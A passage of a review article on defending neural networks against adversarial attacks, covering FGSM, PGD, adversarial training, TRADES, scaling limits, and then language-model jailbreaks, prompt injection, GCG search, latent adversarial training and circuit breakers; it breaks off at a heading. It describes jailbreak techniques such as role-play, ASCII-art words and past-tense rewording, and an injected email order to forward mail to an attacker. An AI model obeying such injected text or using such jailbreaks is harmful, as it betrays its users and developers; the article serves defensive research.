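# Defending deep neural networks against adversarial attacks: what is agreed, what is disputed, and which approaches are becoming standard

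## Adversarial attacks and what a defence has to do

In an adversarial attack on a neural network, the attacker leaves the network unchanged and gives it an input designed to make it fail. Against an image classifier, the input may be a photograph with pixel changes too small for a person to notice. Against a chatbot, it may be a paragraph that gets the model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. A defence is anything that keeps the system working properly on such inputs.

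Adversarial attacks are older than deep learning. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, date the first publication on them to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues fooled spam filters by altering spam emails. Around 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that deep networks, which were then overtaking every other method of image recognition, fail when their inputs are changed in surprisingly small ways. They named the altered inputs adversarial examples. Researchers have since made adversarial examples for speech recognition and malware detection. They have also made physical ones, including printed spectacle frames that mislead face recognition and stickers that mislead a road-sign classifier.

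### What a classifier computes

A neural classifier is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. It takes an image as a list of numbers. For example, a picture from CIFAR-10, a research collection of small photographs in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. The network multiplies these by weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through a simple non-linear function, and repeats this over many layers until it has one score per class. It outputs the class with the highest score.

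Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce the average loss over the training images, where the loss is large when the network gives the correct class a low score. The theoretical argument that this low loss will carry over to new images assumes that they come from the same distribution as the training images, but an attacker's images need not. Starting from an image x that the network f classifies correctly, the attacker looks for an image x′, as close to x as possible, that f assigns to a wrong class.

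### Why tiny changes work

The simplest explanation comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, and it needs no deep network at all. Take a linear classifier, which computes a score by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose the attacker may change each input by at most ε. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker adds ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every input with a negative weight. Each change raises the score, so with n inputs and an average weight size of m, the score rises by ε·m·n. With 10,000 inputs, an average weight size of 0.01 and a change of 0.03, the score rises by 0.03 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 3. If the inputs are pixel values between 0 and 1, no single pixel changes noticeably. Yet if a score of zero separates the two classes and the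 usual logistic function turns scores into probabilities, moving the score from −1.5 to +1.5 raises the classifier's confidence in the wrong class from 18% to 82%.

Random noise of the same size as an adversarial change has almost no effect, which is why ordinary testing misses the problem. If each input moves up or down by 0.03 at random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically shifts by about 0.03, a hundredth of the shift the adversarial change causes. The adversarial change does damage because of its direction, and the damage grows with the number of inputs.

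Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for the attack on linear models to work on them too. Instead of the weights, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives how fast the loss rises as each pixel value increases. Backpropagation, already used in training, computes this gradient with little computation. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) then changes every pixel by a fixed amount, ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. On GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, a change about the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image was enough to change the classification. On handwritten digits, with a much larger change that still left the digits readable, one network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

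The linear explanation of adversarial examples is probably too simple for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its central assumption, that the original image and the attacked one lie in the same linear region, by tracing how a network's output changes along a straight line away from an image. The output was less linear in the FGSM direction than in random directions. Many small changes to the input can still add up to a large change in a linear model's output, but something else must also contribute to the vulnerability of deep networks.

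In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue instead that the cause lies in the data. They define a feature as any function that maps an image to a number. A feature is useful if that number correlates with the correct label, and robust if the correlation survives the worst change the attacker is allowed to make. Training rewards only usefulness, so a network will learn faint patterns that predict the label well but that an attacker can reverse with a tiny change.

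"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" reports an experiment in which each CIFAR-10 training image, say a dog, was altered slightly until an ordinary network classified it as something else, say a cat, and was then relabelled "cat". To a person, the resulting images look mislabelled. A new network was trained on them and tested on normal, correctly labelled images. When the false labels were picked at random, it scored 63.3%, against 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. When every class was assigned a fixed false label, so that the visible shapes consistently suggested the wrong answer, it still scored 43.7%. The tiny alterations must therefore contain information that is valid for real images. This also explains why an attack on one network often works on another, because both have learned the same brittle patterns.

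Researchers dispute how much this account explains. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) object that a truly useful feature should also support learning good general representations of images. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) suggest that many brittle features are small parts of meaningful ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Ilyas and his co-authors themselves allowed that some adversarial examples have other causes.

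Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tried to measure how many attacks exploit features of the data and how many exploit "bugs" of a single network. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and counted an attack on the original as exploiting features if it also shifted the copies' answers, and as a bug if it did not. When each pixel could change by up to 3 steps out of 255, about 40% of the successful attacks were bugs or close to it. At 8 steps the share was 0.2%. A training method that mostly removed the bugs still left the network with 0.6% accuracy under attack at 8 steps. On this evidence, at the size of change that researchers usually study, a defence has to stop the network from relying on patterns that help it classify. Researchers have long disagreed about whether that must reduce accuracy.

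### What the attacker may do

No defence can work against an unlimited attacker. A large enough change can turn a picture of a dog into a picture of a cat, and "cat" is then the right answer. Every serious claim about a defence therefore comes with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources they have. In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, they want a particular wrong answer, which is harder to get.

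The perturbation budget, written ε, limits how much an attacker can change an image, and it depends on how distance is measured. L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change every colour value by up to 8 of the 255 steps in its range, about 3%. L2 distance is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74. An attacker with an L2 budget of 1.74 could instead move three values from one end of the range to the other and leave the rest untouched, which would exceed the L-infinity budget. A network that resists attacks under one measure can fail against attacks under the other.

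Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send queries and see the answers. Black-box attacks can still be practical because recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). A transfer attack avoids most of these queries because the attacker computes the adversarial example on a substitute model and then uses it against the real target.

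Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images a classifier gets right, and robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a stated attack and budget. In Crawford and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary network had a clean accuracy of 94.1% and a robust accuracy of 0.7% at a budget of 8/255.

### The standard attack

Most robust accuracies in the literature come from projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the benchmark attack. It takes many small FGSM steps where FGSM takes one big one:

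xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here xᵗ is the image after t steps, y the correct label, θ the network's parameters, L the loss, ∇ₓ the gradient with respect to the image, α the step size, and Π the projection that pulls the image back inside the budget.

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
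4. Clip any value that is now more than ε from its original, or outside the valid range of 0 to 255.
5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times, and if there is computing power to spare, start again from another random point.

With ε = 8 and α = 2, a random start might move a colour value from 100 to 103. If the gradient stays positive, the next steps take it to 105, 107 and then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. The attack updates the other 3,071 values in the same way at each step, and because it recomputes the gradient each time, it can follow a loss that curves.

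Taking more steps makes an attack stronger. Mądry and colleagues tested a network they had trained to resist attacks, at a budget of 8. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. When they computed the seven-step attack on a separately trained copy and transferred it to the original, accuracy was 64.2%. A robust accuracy therefore means little unless the reader knows which attack was used, and it is only an upper limit, because a better attack may exist. But when Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images, it kept ending at nearly the same loss. They took this as a sign that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they could not rule out rare points with higher loss that PGD never reached.

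With a limit of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a small picture can take up to 17 settings, which gives roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰ permitted versions of that picture. The network has to classify all of them correctly, because an attacker needs only one error. Checking every version is infeasible, and failing to find an error by searching is weak evidence that none exists. Many published defences therefore looked sound until someone attacked them properly.

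### The same problem in language models

A language model takes in text and continues it, and developers train it to refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to produce what it was trained to refuse. Users write some jailbreaks by hand, for instance by asking the model to play a character without scruples, or by putting the request in a code that the model can read but that its safety training never covered. Other jailbreaks come from a search much like PGD. The attacker picks an objective, such as a reply that begins with "Sure", and runs an algorithm that looks for a string of characters that achieves it when added to the request. Vassilev and colleagues note that strings found using models whose parameters are public can also work on models that outsiders can only query.

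In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually a third party and the user is the victim. The attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. For example, a model that handles someone's email might read a message containing an order to forward certain emails to the attacker, and do it. The danger grows with agents, which are systems in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools. A draft taxonomy that NIST (2026) released in November concentrates on agents.

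As in the setup already described, the attacker controls an input, does not change the model's parameters, and searches for one that produces a chosen failure. There are three differences from that setup, and each makes defence harder.

Text is discrete. A pixel can get 1% brighter, but there is no word 1% of the way from "steal" to "borrow". Attackers have to swap whole words or characters and test the result, so gradient methods work less smoothly. That handicaps the attacker a little, but it also deprives the defender of much of the mathematics built for continuous changes. (Models that accept pictures as well as text give the attacker the continuous input back.)

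"Small change" also has no agreed meaning in text. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack that draws a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters. A chatbot that refuses the plain word answers the drawing, although the two prompts have the same meaning and differ only in their characters, by a large number. Someone writing a jailbreak also has no original text to stay close to. Without a perturbation budget, robust accuracy in the strict sense is undefined, so researchers instead report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts or of targets on which the attack works. Someone also has to judge whether each reply counts as a success, because replies don't have a correct label as images do.

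The last difference is that the models, as Vassilev and colleagues put it, "combine the data and instruction channels". The developer's rules, the user's request and the text of a stranger's web page all reach the model as one sequence of text, and no mechanism guarantees that the model won't follow instructions in the web page.

Researchers and developers defend models in five main ways. They can train the model on attacks until it handles them. They can rely only on defences with a mathematical proof that no change to the input within a set limit alters the model's answer. They can use a separate system to clean or block suspicious inputs and outputs. They can assume that the model will sometimes be fooled and limit the damage it can then do. Or they can keep attacking their own systems and fixing the weaknesses they find.

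## The case for training image classifiers on attacks

In adversarial training, a program attacks the network throughout training and the network learns from the attacked images, so brittle patterns no longer help it. Supporters argue that robustness must be learned because, if the weakness lies in the patterns a network relies on, a filter or trick added afterwards does not remove the weakness.

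Their best evidence is that adversarial training has outlasted many other defences. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) lists five CIFAR-10 defences that worked mainly by hiding useful gradients from the attacker. Once other researchers had designed attacks for them, these defences kept between 0% and 15% robust accuracy. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% under a standard PGD attack. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) reports that the competitive models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, still rely on adversarial training. The leaderboard is slightly weaker evidence because it excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation while classifying, since attackers have so often broken them.

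### The objective and the training loop

Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside the average loss that training minimises:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is a change to the image, S is the set of changes that the budget allows, and E is the average over the training images. The other symbols mean the same as in the PGD formula. The inner part, the attack, searches for the permitted change that raises the loss most. The outer part, the training, searches for parameters that keep this worst loss small. If the worst loss on an image is close to zero, no permitted change fools the network on that image, even one found by an attack invented later. This makes the formula more attractive than training against one known attack.

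The catch is that nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. PGD only approximates it, so what the network really learns to resist is the worst change PGD can find. With the settings that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, training goes like this:

1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Move each image to a random point within the budget of 8/255.
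3. Hold the parameters fixed and run seven PGD steps of size 2/255 on each image.
4. Feed the attacked images to the network and compute the loss against the original labels.
5. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the parameters, and adjust the parameters slightly to lower it.
6. Take the next batch and attack the network as it now stands.

Step 6 matters because the network changes with every update. Attacks computed in advance would soon be out of date, and the network could learn to handle only those images.

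Adjusting the parameters in step 5 also changes which attack is the worst one, so an update against the current attack might make the network vulnerable to another. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, shows that a small enough update based on the gradient at the worst attack still lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, and neither condition holds for neural networks trained with PGD. Mądry and colleagues nevertheless found that the loss on attacked images fell steadily when they trained networks this way.

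Mądry and colleagues also found that robust networks have to be bigger. For example, a straight line might separate two classes of points on a sheet of paper. If an attacker can move each point anywhere within a square around it, the line will probably cut through some of the squares, and a boundary that avoids them all has to bend in many places. A small network may be unable to represent such a boundary. When they trained small networks against PGD, some ended up giving the same answer for every image, although they could classify well after ordinary training.

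On handwritten digits, the strongest attacks left their larger network with 89.3% accuracy, about twice the figure for CIFAR-10. They concluded that "secure neural networks are within reach" but called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory".

### What it costs, and what the cheap versions risk

An ordinary training step needs one forward pass through the network, to compute the scores, and one backward pass, to compute the gradients. Adversarial training with ten steps of PGD adds ten more of each, so it takes eleven times as many passes. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, counted arithmetic operations instead and found that a common version of adversarial training needs about nine times as many as ordinary training. The figure is lower because the attack needs gradients only for the image,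 not the parameters, which roughly halves the work in each of the attack's backward passes.

Two well-known methods avoid most of this extra computation. "Free" adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses each backward pass both to update the parameters and to improve the attack. "Fast" adversarial training, which Wong and colleagues proposed in 2020, replaces the many PGD steps with a single FGSM step from a random starting point, so each batch needs only about two forward and two backward passes.

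Single-step training can fail suddenly, a problem researchers call catastrophic overfitting. Within one or a few epochs (passes through the training images), accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero, while accuracy under FGSM rises sharply, sometimes above the accuracy on clean images. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) tested such a network with FGSM changes of many sizes. Accuracy was high at some sizes, such as 6/255, but fell sharply at others, such as 2/255. The network had learned to classify images correctly at the size of change used in training but had become unreliable at smaller sizes. PGD easily finds the smaller changes that fool the network because it takes small steps.

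Their remedy, SORA, adapts the step size to the shape of the loss. It compares the gradients before and after the step, and the second takes almost no extra computation because it comes from the backward pass that updates the parameters. If the two agree, the loss is close to linear and a long step is safe. SORA shortens the step for the next batch when they disagree, since this means the loss has curved. It also draws a random step size for each colour value, so that the attacks aren't all at the same distance from the original image. In one run of ordinary single-step training, agreement between the gradients began to fall around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged.

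Several older single-step methods also avoid the collapse on CIFAR-10, so Teymourian and colleagues tried PathMNIST, a collection of medical images in which the classes look more alike. At a budget of 8/255, two of the older methods, N-FGSM and AAER, each had 1.9% robust accuracy, while SORA kept 35.5% and had the highest clean accuracy of the three, at 84.9%. The researchers searched for better settings for the older methods but found none that worked on PathMNIST without a large loss elsewhere. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs, SORA's lead was much smaller, at 18.6% against 17.2% and 15.5%. A single-step method that seems sound on CIFAR-10 can therefore give almost no protection on other images, and the only way to find out is to test it with a multi-step attack.

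### Weighing clean images against attacked ones

The objective of Mądry and colleagues gives no separate weight to unaltered images. Zhang and colleagues split robust error into two parts. The first is the share of images that the network gets wrong even without an attack. The second is the share that it gets right, but that lie so close to the boundary between classes that a permitted change can push them across. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each part:

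L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′))

The first term is ordinary training on the clean image x. In the second, x′ is an attacked version of the image, and the loss measures how far the network's output on x′ differs from its output on x. The correct label y doesn't appear there. The attack looks for the version of the image that changes the network's mind most, and training then pulls the two outputs together. (The algorithm has to add a little random noise to x before the first PGD step. At x itself the two outputs are identical, so the gradient is zero and the attack wouldn't move.)

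The weight 1/λ, which later papers usually write as β, sets the balance between clean accuracy and robustness. For a fairly small network on CIFAR-10, a weight of 0.1 gave 91.3% clean and 26.5% robust accuracy. A weight of 1 gave 87.0% and 44.7%, and a weight of 5 gave 81.7% and 50.6%. The second gain in robustness was smaller than the first and came with a larger loss of clean accuracy, though researchers dispute whether every method must make this tradeoff. In a larger network, TRADES with a weight of 1 slightly beat the network of Mądry and colleagues on both measures. With a weight of 6, its robust accuracy was 56.6% against their 47.0% under the same attack, and its clean accuracy was 84.9% against their 87.3%.

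TRADES became the standard loss for the strongest networks. Its second term needs no labels, so networks can also train on unlabelled images, which is useful because adversarial training needs a great many images.

### Synthetic images and borrowed features

Partway through adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images often starts to drop, even though the training loss keeps falling and clean accuracy stays stable. In this problem, called robust overfitting, the network keeps getting better at resisting attacks on the training images in ways that don't carry over to new ones. It happens more slowly than the collapse of single-step training and also affects training with full PGD.

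More images help, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 for training. In 2023 Wang and colleagues addressed this with diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and can then generate new images from pure noise. They generated up to 50 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images and trained classifiers on attacked versions of them. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, adversarial training without synthetic images reaches 55.3% robust accuracy. This rises to 63.4% with one million synthetic images, 67.3% with 20 million and longer training, and 70.7% with 50 million and a much larger network. Clean accuracy also rises, from 84.6% to 93.3%.

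It is strange that the synthetic images help, because the diffusion model that made them learned from the same 50,000 photographs and can't add any new facts about frogs or trucks. Researchers haven't settled why they help. They have mostly credited the images' realism, and Bartoldson and colleagues found that more realistic synthetic images give more robust networks. Huang and colleagues suspect that realism isn't the main reason. They point to earlier evidence that synthetic images are easier to classify than real ones, and they found that networks trained on synthetic images needed fewer independent directions in their internal representation to classify well.

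Huang and colleagues also use the diffusion model in a second way. To remove noise from a picture, a diffusion model has to represent what the picture shows, and it has to do so from a damaged copy. A robust classifier needs something similar. Their method adds a term to the usual training loss:

1. Attack the training image with PGD, as before.
2. Feed the attacked image to the classifier and record its internal features, the numbers just before the final layer.
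3. Feed the original image, with slight noise, to a frozen diffusion model and record the features in its middle layers.
4. Translate the classifier's features into the diffusion model's format with a small extra network, which trains along with the classifier.
5. Reward the classifier for making the two sets of features point in the same direction.

The diffusion model and the extra network are used only during training, so the finished classifier runs as fast as before. Training takes about 4% longer on CIFAR-10 and 13% longer on ImageNet. The robust accuracies below were measured against AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks on which most researchers now report results. Every row starts from the synthetic-data recipe.

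| Images and budget | Network | Clean accuracy, without and with the extra term | Robust accuracy, without and with the extra term |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WRN-28-10 | 92.44%, 93.17% | 67.31%, 67.86% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ViT-B/2 | 94.35%, 95.13% | 71.31%, 72.03% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WRN-28-10 | 68.34%, 69.85% | 35.72%, 36.27% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | ViT-B/2 | 68.53%, 69.95% | 36.52%, 37.43% |
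| ImageNet, 4/255 | ConvNeXt-B | 74.40%, 76.30% | 54.34%, 56.42% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ViT-B/16 | 74.67%, 76.86% | 54.88%, 55.53% |

The gains are small but consistent, and clean and robust accuracy rise together. (CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.) Two control experiments suggest that the diffusion model contributes something the other models tested don't. When Huang and colleagues instead used features from a network of the same design trained to classify noisy images, robust accuracy in a smaller CIFAR-10 set-up fell to 62.6%, below the 63.4% they got with no extra term. When they took features from three widely used image models that weren't trained to remove noise, training collapsed within a few epochs.

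But diffusion features can't replace adversarial training. An earlier proposal put a simple classifier on a frozen diffusion model and reported 46.0% robust accuracy. That system adds random noise to each input, and when Huang and colleagues let the attack average over the noise, robust accuracy dropped to 17.3%.

Bartoldson and colleagues had already reached 73.71% on CIFAR-10 at this budget in 2024, above the 72.03% in the table. Their network had 366 million parameters, was trained on 500 million images, and reached 93.68% clean accuracy. Since the large gains up to 2023, the best of these results have risen by only about three percentage points.

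Most of the progress since 2017 has come from scale and data. A small network trained for 100 epochs on the original photographs still gets results similar to those of the early years. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 44.3% accuracy under AutoAttack for such a network, and 47.3% with an added small module that rescales the network's internal signals. The module appears to add 9.5 points under 20-step PGD, a weaker attack, so much of that gain disappears under AutoAttack.

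### How far scale can go

If bigger networks and more images help, enough of both might solve the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this in 2024. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying realism. They then fitted a formula that predicts the loss on attacked test images. For synthetic images as good as real ones, it is:

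L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, but the last does not. A second fit converts the loss L into accuracy under PGD: accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L.

For a network with 316 million parameters trained on 100 million images, the terms are 0.06, 0.14 and 0.48, which gives a predicted accuracy of about 74%. Making both the network and the data ten times larger takes a hundred times the computing and raises predicted accuracy to 81%. Another hundredfold increase in computing raises it to about 85%. With unlimited computing, only the 0.48 term remains, and accuracy levels off at 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take around 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors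 of the time.

The exact height of the plateau is uncertain. The estimate assumes perfect synthetic images. With images from one of the best generators at the time, the constant is 0.56, which converts to about 84%. A different formula fitted to the same experiments has a constant of 0.52, or about 87%. All of these figures are extrapolations over many orders of magnitude from one family of networks and one training method, so they can't rule out a better method, but they all put the limit of this recipe well below 100%.

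The formula implied that the previous best network was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. With the same computing budget, a network less than a third of the size, trained on more images, reached 71.6%, compared with 70.7% for the larger network.

Bartoldson and colleagues then asked why there was a plateau, and examined the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that accepts pictures, tried to classify them. The people often failed too. Assuming they would have classified all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy was 90.5%. The team judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning that the picture no longer clearly matched its label. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. For example, one picture of a horse now looked like a dog.

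So some of the missing percentage points may not reflect real mistakes. An attack on an ordinary network adds what looks like faint static, but an attack on a robust network has to alter what the picture shows. In a 32-by-32 picture, a budget of 8/255 is sometimes enough to do that. If a horse has been made to look like a dog, a network that answers "dog" has arguably made no mistake. Without these invalid images, the best network's score rises from 73.7% to 79.5%. Three colleagues are a very small sample, and the close match between their score and the predicted plateau may be partly luck. But the finding that some of these images fool people doesn't depend on the formula, and it means that a perfect score on this test is neither possible nor desirable.

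Training on more ordinary photographs, rather than on attacks, seems to make models only modestly more robust. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attacks were visible changes that need no knowledge of the model, such as overlaid patterns, pasted objects and artistic renditions, so the results can't be compared with AutoAttack figures. On average, the attack success rate was 3.2 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in training images and 13.4 points lower for each tenfold increase in model size. By that estimate, going from the smallest collection to the largest would lower the success rate by only about 13 points. Models trained on more data also tended to be larger, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Careful selection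 of the images seemed to matter more than their number. The best model, DINOv2-G, had an attack success rate of 10.3%, and models trained on about 155 times as much data only came close to it.

This is some evidence in favour of adversarial training. Collecting more ordinary images is a slow way to make a network robust, even to crude attacks. When Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned a standard network on images with patterns laid over them, it learned to handle patterns with new shapes, but not new colours.

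### Computing power and real photographs

Critics object that the method takes too much computation for the protection it gives. The network that scored 73.7% took about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations to train, roughly a thirtieth of what Bartoldson and colleagues estimate for Llama 7B, a language model from 2023. That is a lot of computation for sorting small images into ten classes, and the network still misclassified about a quarter of the attacked images. Bartoldson and colleagues accept the point and say progress will have to come from better algorithms and network designs.

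But the extra computation is needed only once, during training. An adversarially trained classifier then runs as fast as any other of its size, whereas a defence that cleans each image with a diffusion model needs extra computation for every query. Developers can also start from a network that is already trained. For ImageNet, Huang and colleagues trained such networks for a further 100 epochs against a three-step attack. Each epoch took about 20 minutes on four high-end processors, or some 33 hours per network, which is feasible for many university groups. Starting from a trained network also improved the result: without the extra diffusion term, robust accuracy was 54.9%, against 48.1% for the same network trained from scratch. The objection is therefore strong against the hope of reaching human level through scale, but much weaker against using adversarial training at all.

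The other objection is that CIFAR-10 is a poor stand-in for the images that real systems process. ImageNet comes closer, with a thousand classes and pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. Each picture has 49 times as many values as one from CIFAR-10, and if damage grows with the number of inputs, as it does in a linear model, a change of the same size can do much more harm. Researchers usually test ImageNet networks at 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 budget. Even so, the best network in the table above classifies only 56.4% of attacked images correctly, compared with 76.3% of clean ones. The method does work on larger images, since an undefended network would score close to zero, but a system with this error rate under attack can't be left to make important decisions by itself.

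ImageNet is a tidy collection with one label per picture, whereas a car's camera or a content filter sees cluttered scenes. Real attackers also don't have to keep their changes within 4/255 or use the kind of change the network trained on. Huang and colleagues themselves warn that good scores on the standard tests may give "a false sense of security". Classes of medical images can differ in fine texture, so a permitted change may be large compared with the difference between them. Teymourian and colleagues reached 35.5% on PathMNIST, far better than the other low-compute methods they list, but an attacker still succeeds on most images.

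## The case for training language models to resist manipulation

An email assistant, a coding agent and a shop's chatbot may all run on the same language model, though they come from different companies, few of which employ security specialists. Training can build resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection into the model's weights (its parameters), so that every application inherits it, even if its makers never thought about attacks. Training also doesn't slow the finished model, as *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) notes of its own method.

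Another argument for this training is that recognizing manipulation can depend on context. An order to forward an email is normal if it comes from the user but hostile if it comes from a stranger's message. The model already reads the user's instructions and the stranger's message, along with its assigned task, so it is well placed to tell the two orders apart.

The obvious plan is to copy what works for image classifiers, but the step that makes adversarial training strong is much harder with text.

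### Why the search for attacks is harder in text

An attack on images searches for the worst change within the perturbation budget. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) replaces the budget with a broader set, T, of every change an attacker could make to an input without changing the correct response. Nobody can write down T for text, because it includes role-play, translations, codes and tricks that nobody has invented yet, and because deciding whether a disguised request still breaks the developer's rules takes judgement.

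Even a narrow T is hard to search. An attacker who may only add 20 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10¹⁰⁰ possible additions. PGD's small steps don't work on discrete tokens, so the best-known search for text, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the gradient only to shortlist promising swaps, then runs the model on each to find the best. It typically tests hundreds of swaps per step, for hundreds of steps, whereas Mądry and colleagues needed seven steps per picture. Running GCG on every example after every update would take far too much computation.

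So developers have mostly trained on attacks that they collected beforehand. Refusal training typically goes like this:

1. Collect harmful requests and disguise them with jailbreaks that worked on earlier models.
2. Write a safe reply to each one, or have a model generate it.
3. Add harmless requests with helpful replies, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.
4. Adjust the parameters to make these replies more likely.
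5. Let the model answer further prompts, score its answers against the developer's rules, and reinforce the high-scoring ones.

This procedure has no inner maximum. The attacks don't adapt as the model changes, so it can lower its loss just by learning to recognise the wording of the jailbreaks in the collection. Zaremba and colleagues compare the result to a game of "whack-a-mole". They saw something of the sort when they tested OpenAI's o1 models with a many-shot attack, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying. It succeeded less than 5% of the time on a set of harmful requests, but up to 25% of the time after they rewrote the requests in the past tense. (Part of that rise may be innocent, since a question about how people once did something can be a question about history.)

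### Attacking the activations instead of the words

Latent adversarial training gets around the search problem by attacking the model from the inside. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and transforms the lists layer by layer. These intermediate numbers, the activations, are continuous, so PGD works on them:

1. Feed the model a harmful request and pause at a chosen layer.
2. Use PGD to find a change δ to the activations, within a length limit, that makes a harmful reply most likely.
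3. Hold δ fixed and adjust the parameters so that the model refuses anyway.
4. Repeat with the next batch, mixing in ordinary text so that the model keeps its abilities.

Every jailbreak works by changing the model's activations, so a model that resists all small changes to them should also resist some jailbreaks that nobody has written yet. But nobody knows how far a real jailbreak moves the activations, so the limit on δ, the change added during training, is a guess. Some jailbreaks may exceed that limit, and the model may train on some changes that no text could cause.

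The method in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) uses no attacker at all. Its premise is that a model has to pass through certain internal states to write harmful text, whatever trick started it off, so training should disrupt those states:

1. Collect harmful texts and harmless ones, and include ordinary refusals among the harmless ones.
2. Run each text through the model in training and through a frozen copy of the original, and record the activations of both, h and h₀.
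3. On harmful texts, penalise max(0, cos(h, h₀)), which is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.
4. On harmless texts, penalise the distance between h and h₀.

A model trained this way tends to become incoherent when a jailbreak gets it to start a harmful answer. Researchers tested this with a reply whose harmful opening they had written themselves, and found that the model's activations diverged from the original model's. They suggest that a small detector could watch for this divergence and end the reply with a notice. Leaving refusals out of the harmless training texts made the model more robust but less capable.

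They had also claimed high robustness to attacks that alter the input vectors directly rather than choosing words. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made a few simple changes to such an attack and reached a 100% success rate. The attack requires the model's weights, so it matters more for models that anyone can download than for those behind a company's interface. I think the result refutes this claim but not the whole method.

 

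According to Schwinn, new defences have repeatedly looked strong because their first tests were too lenient, a problem that goes back to computer vision. An October 2025 study that broke twelve published defences supports his view.

### Teaching a model whose instructions count

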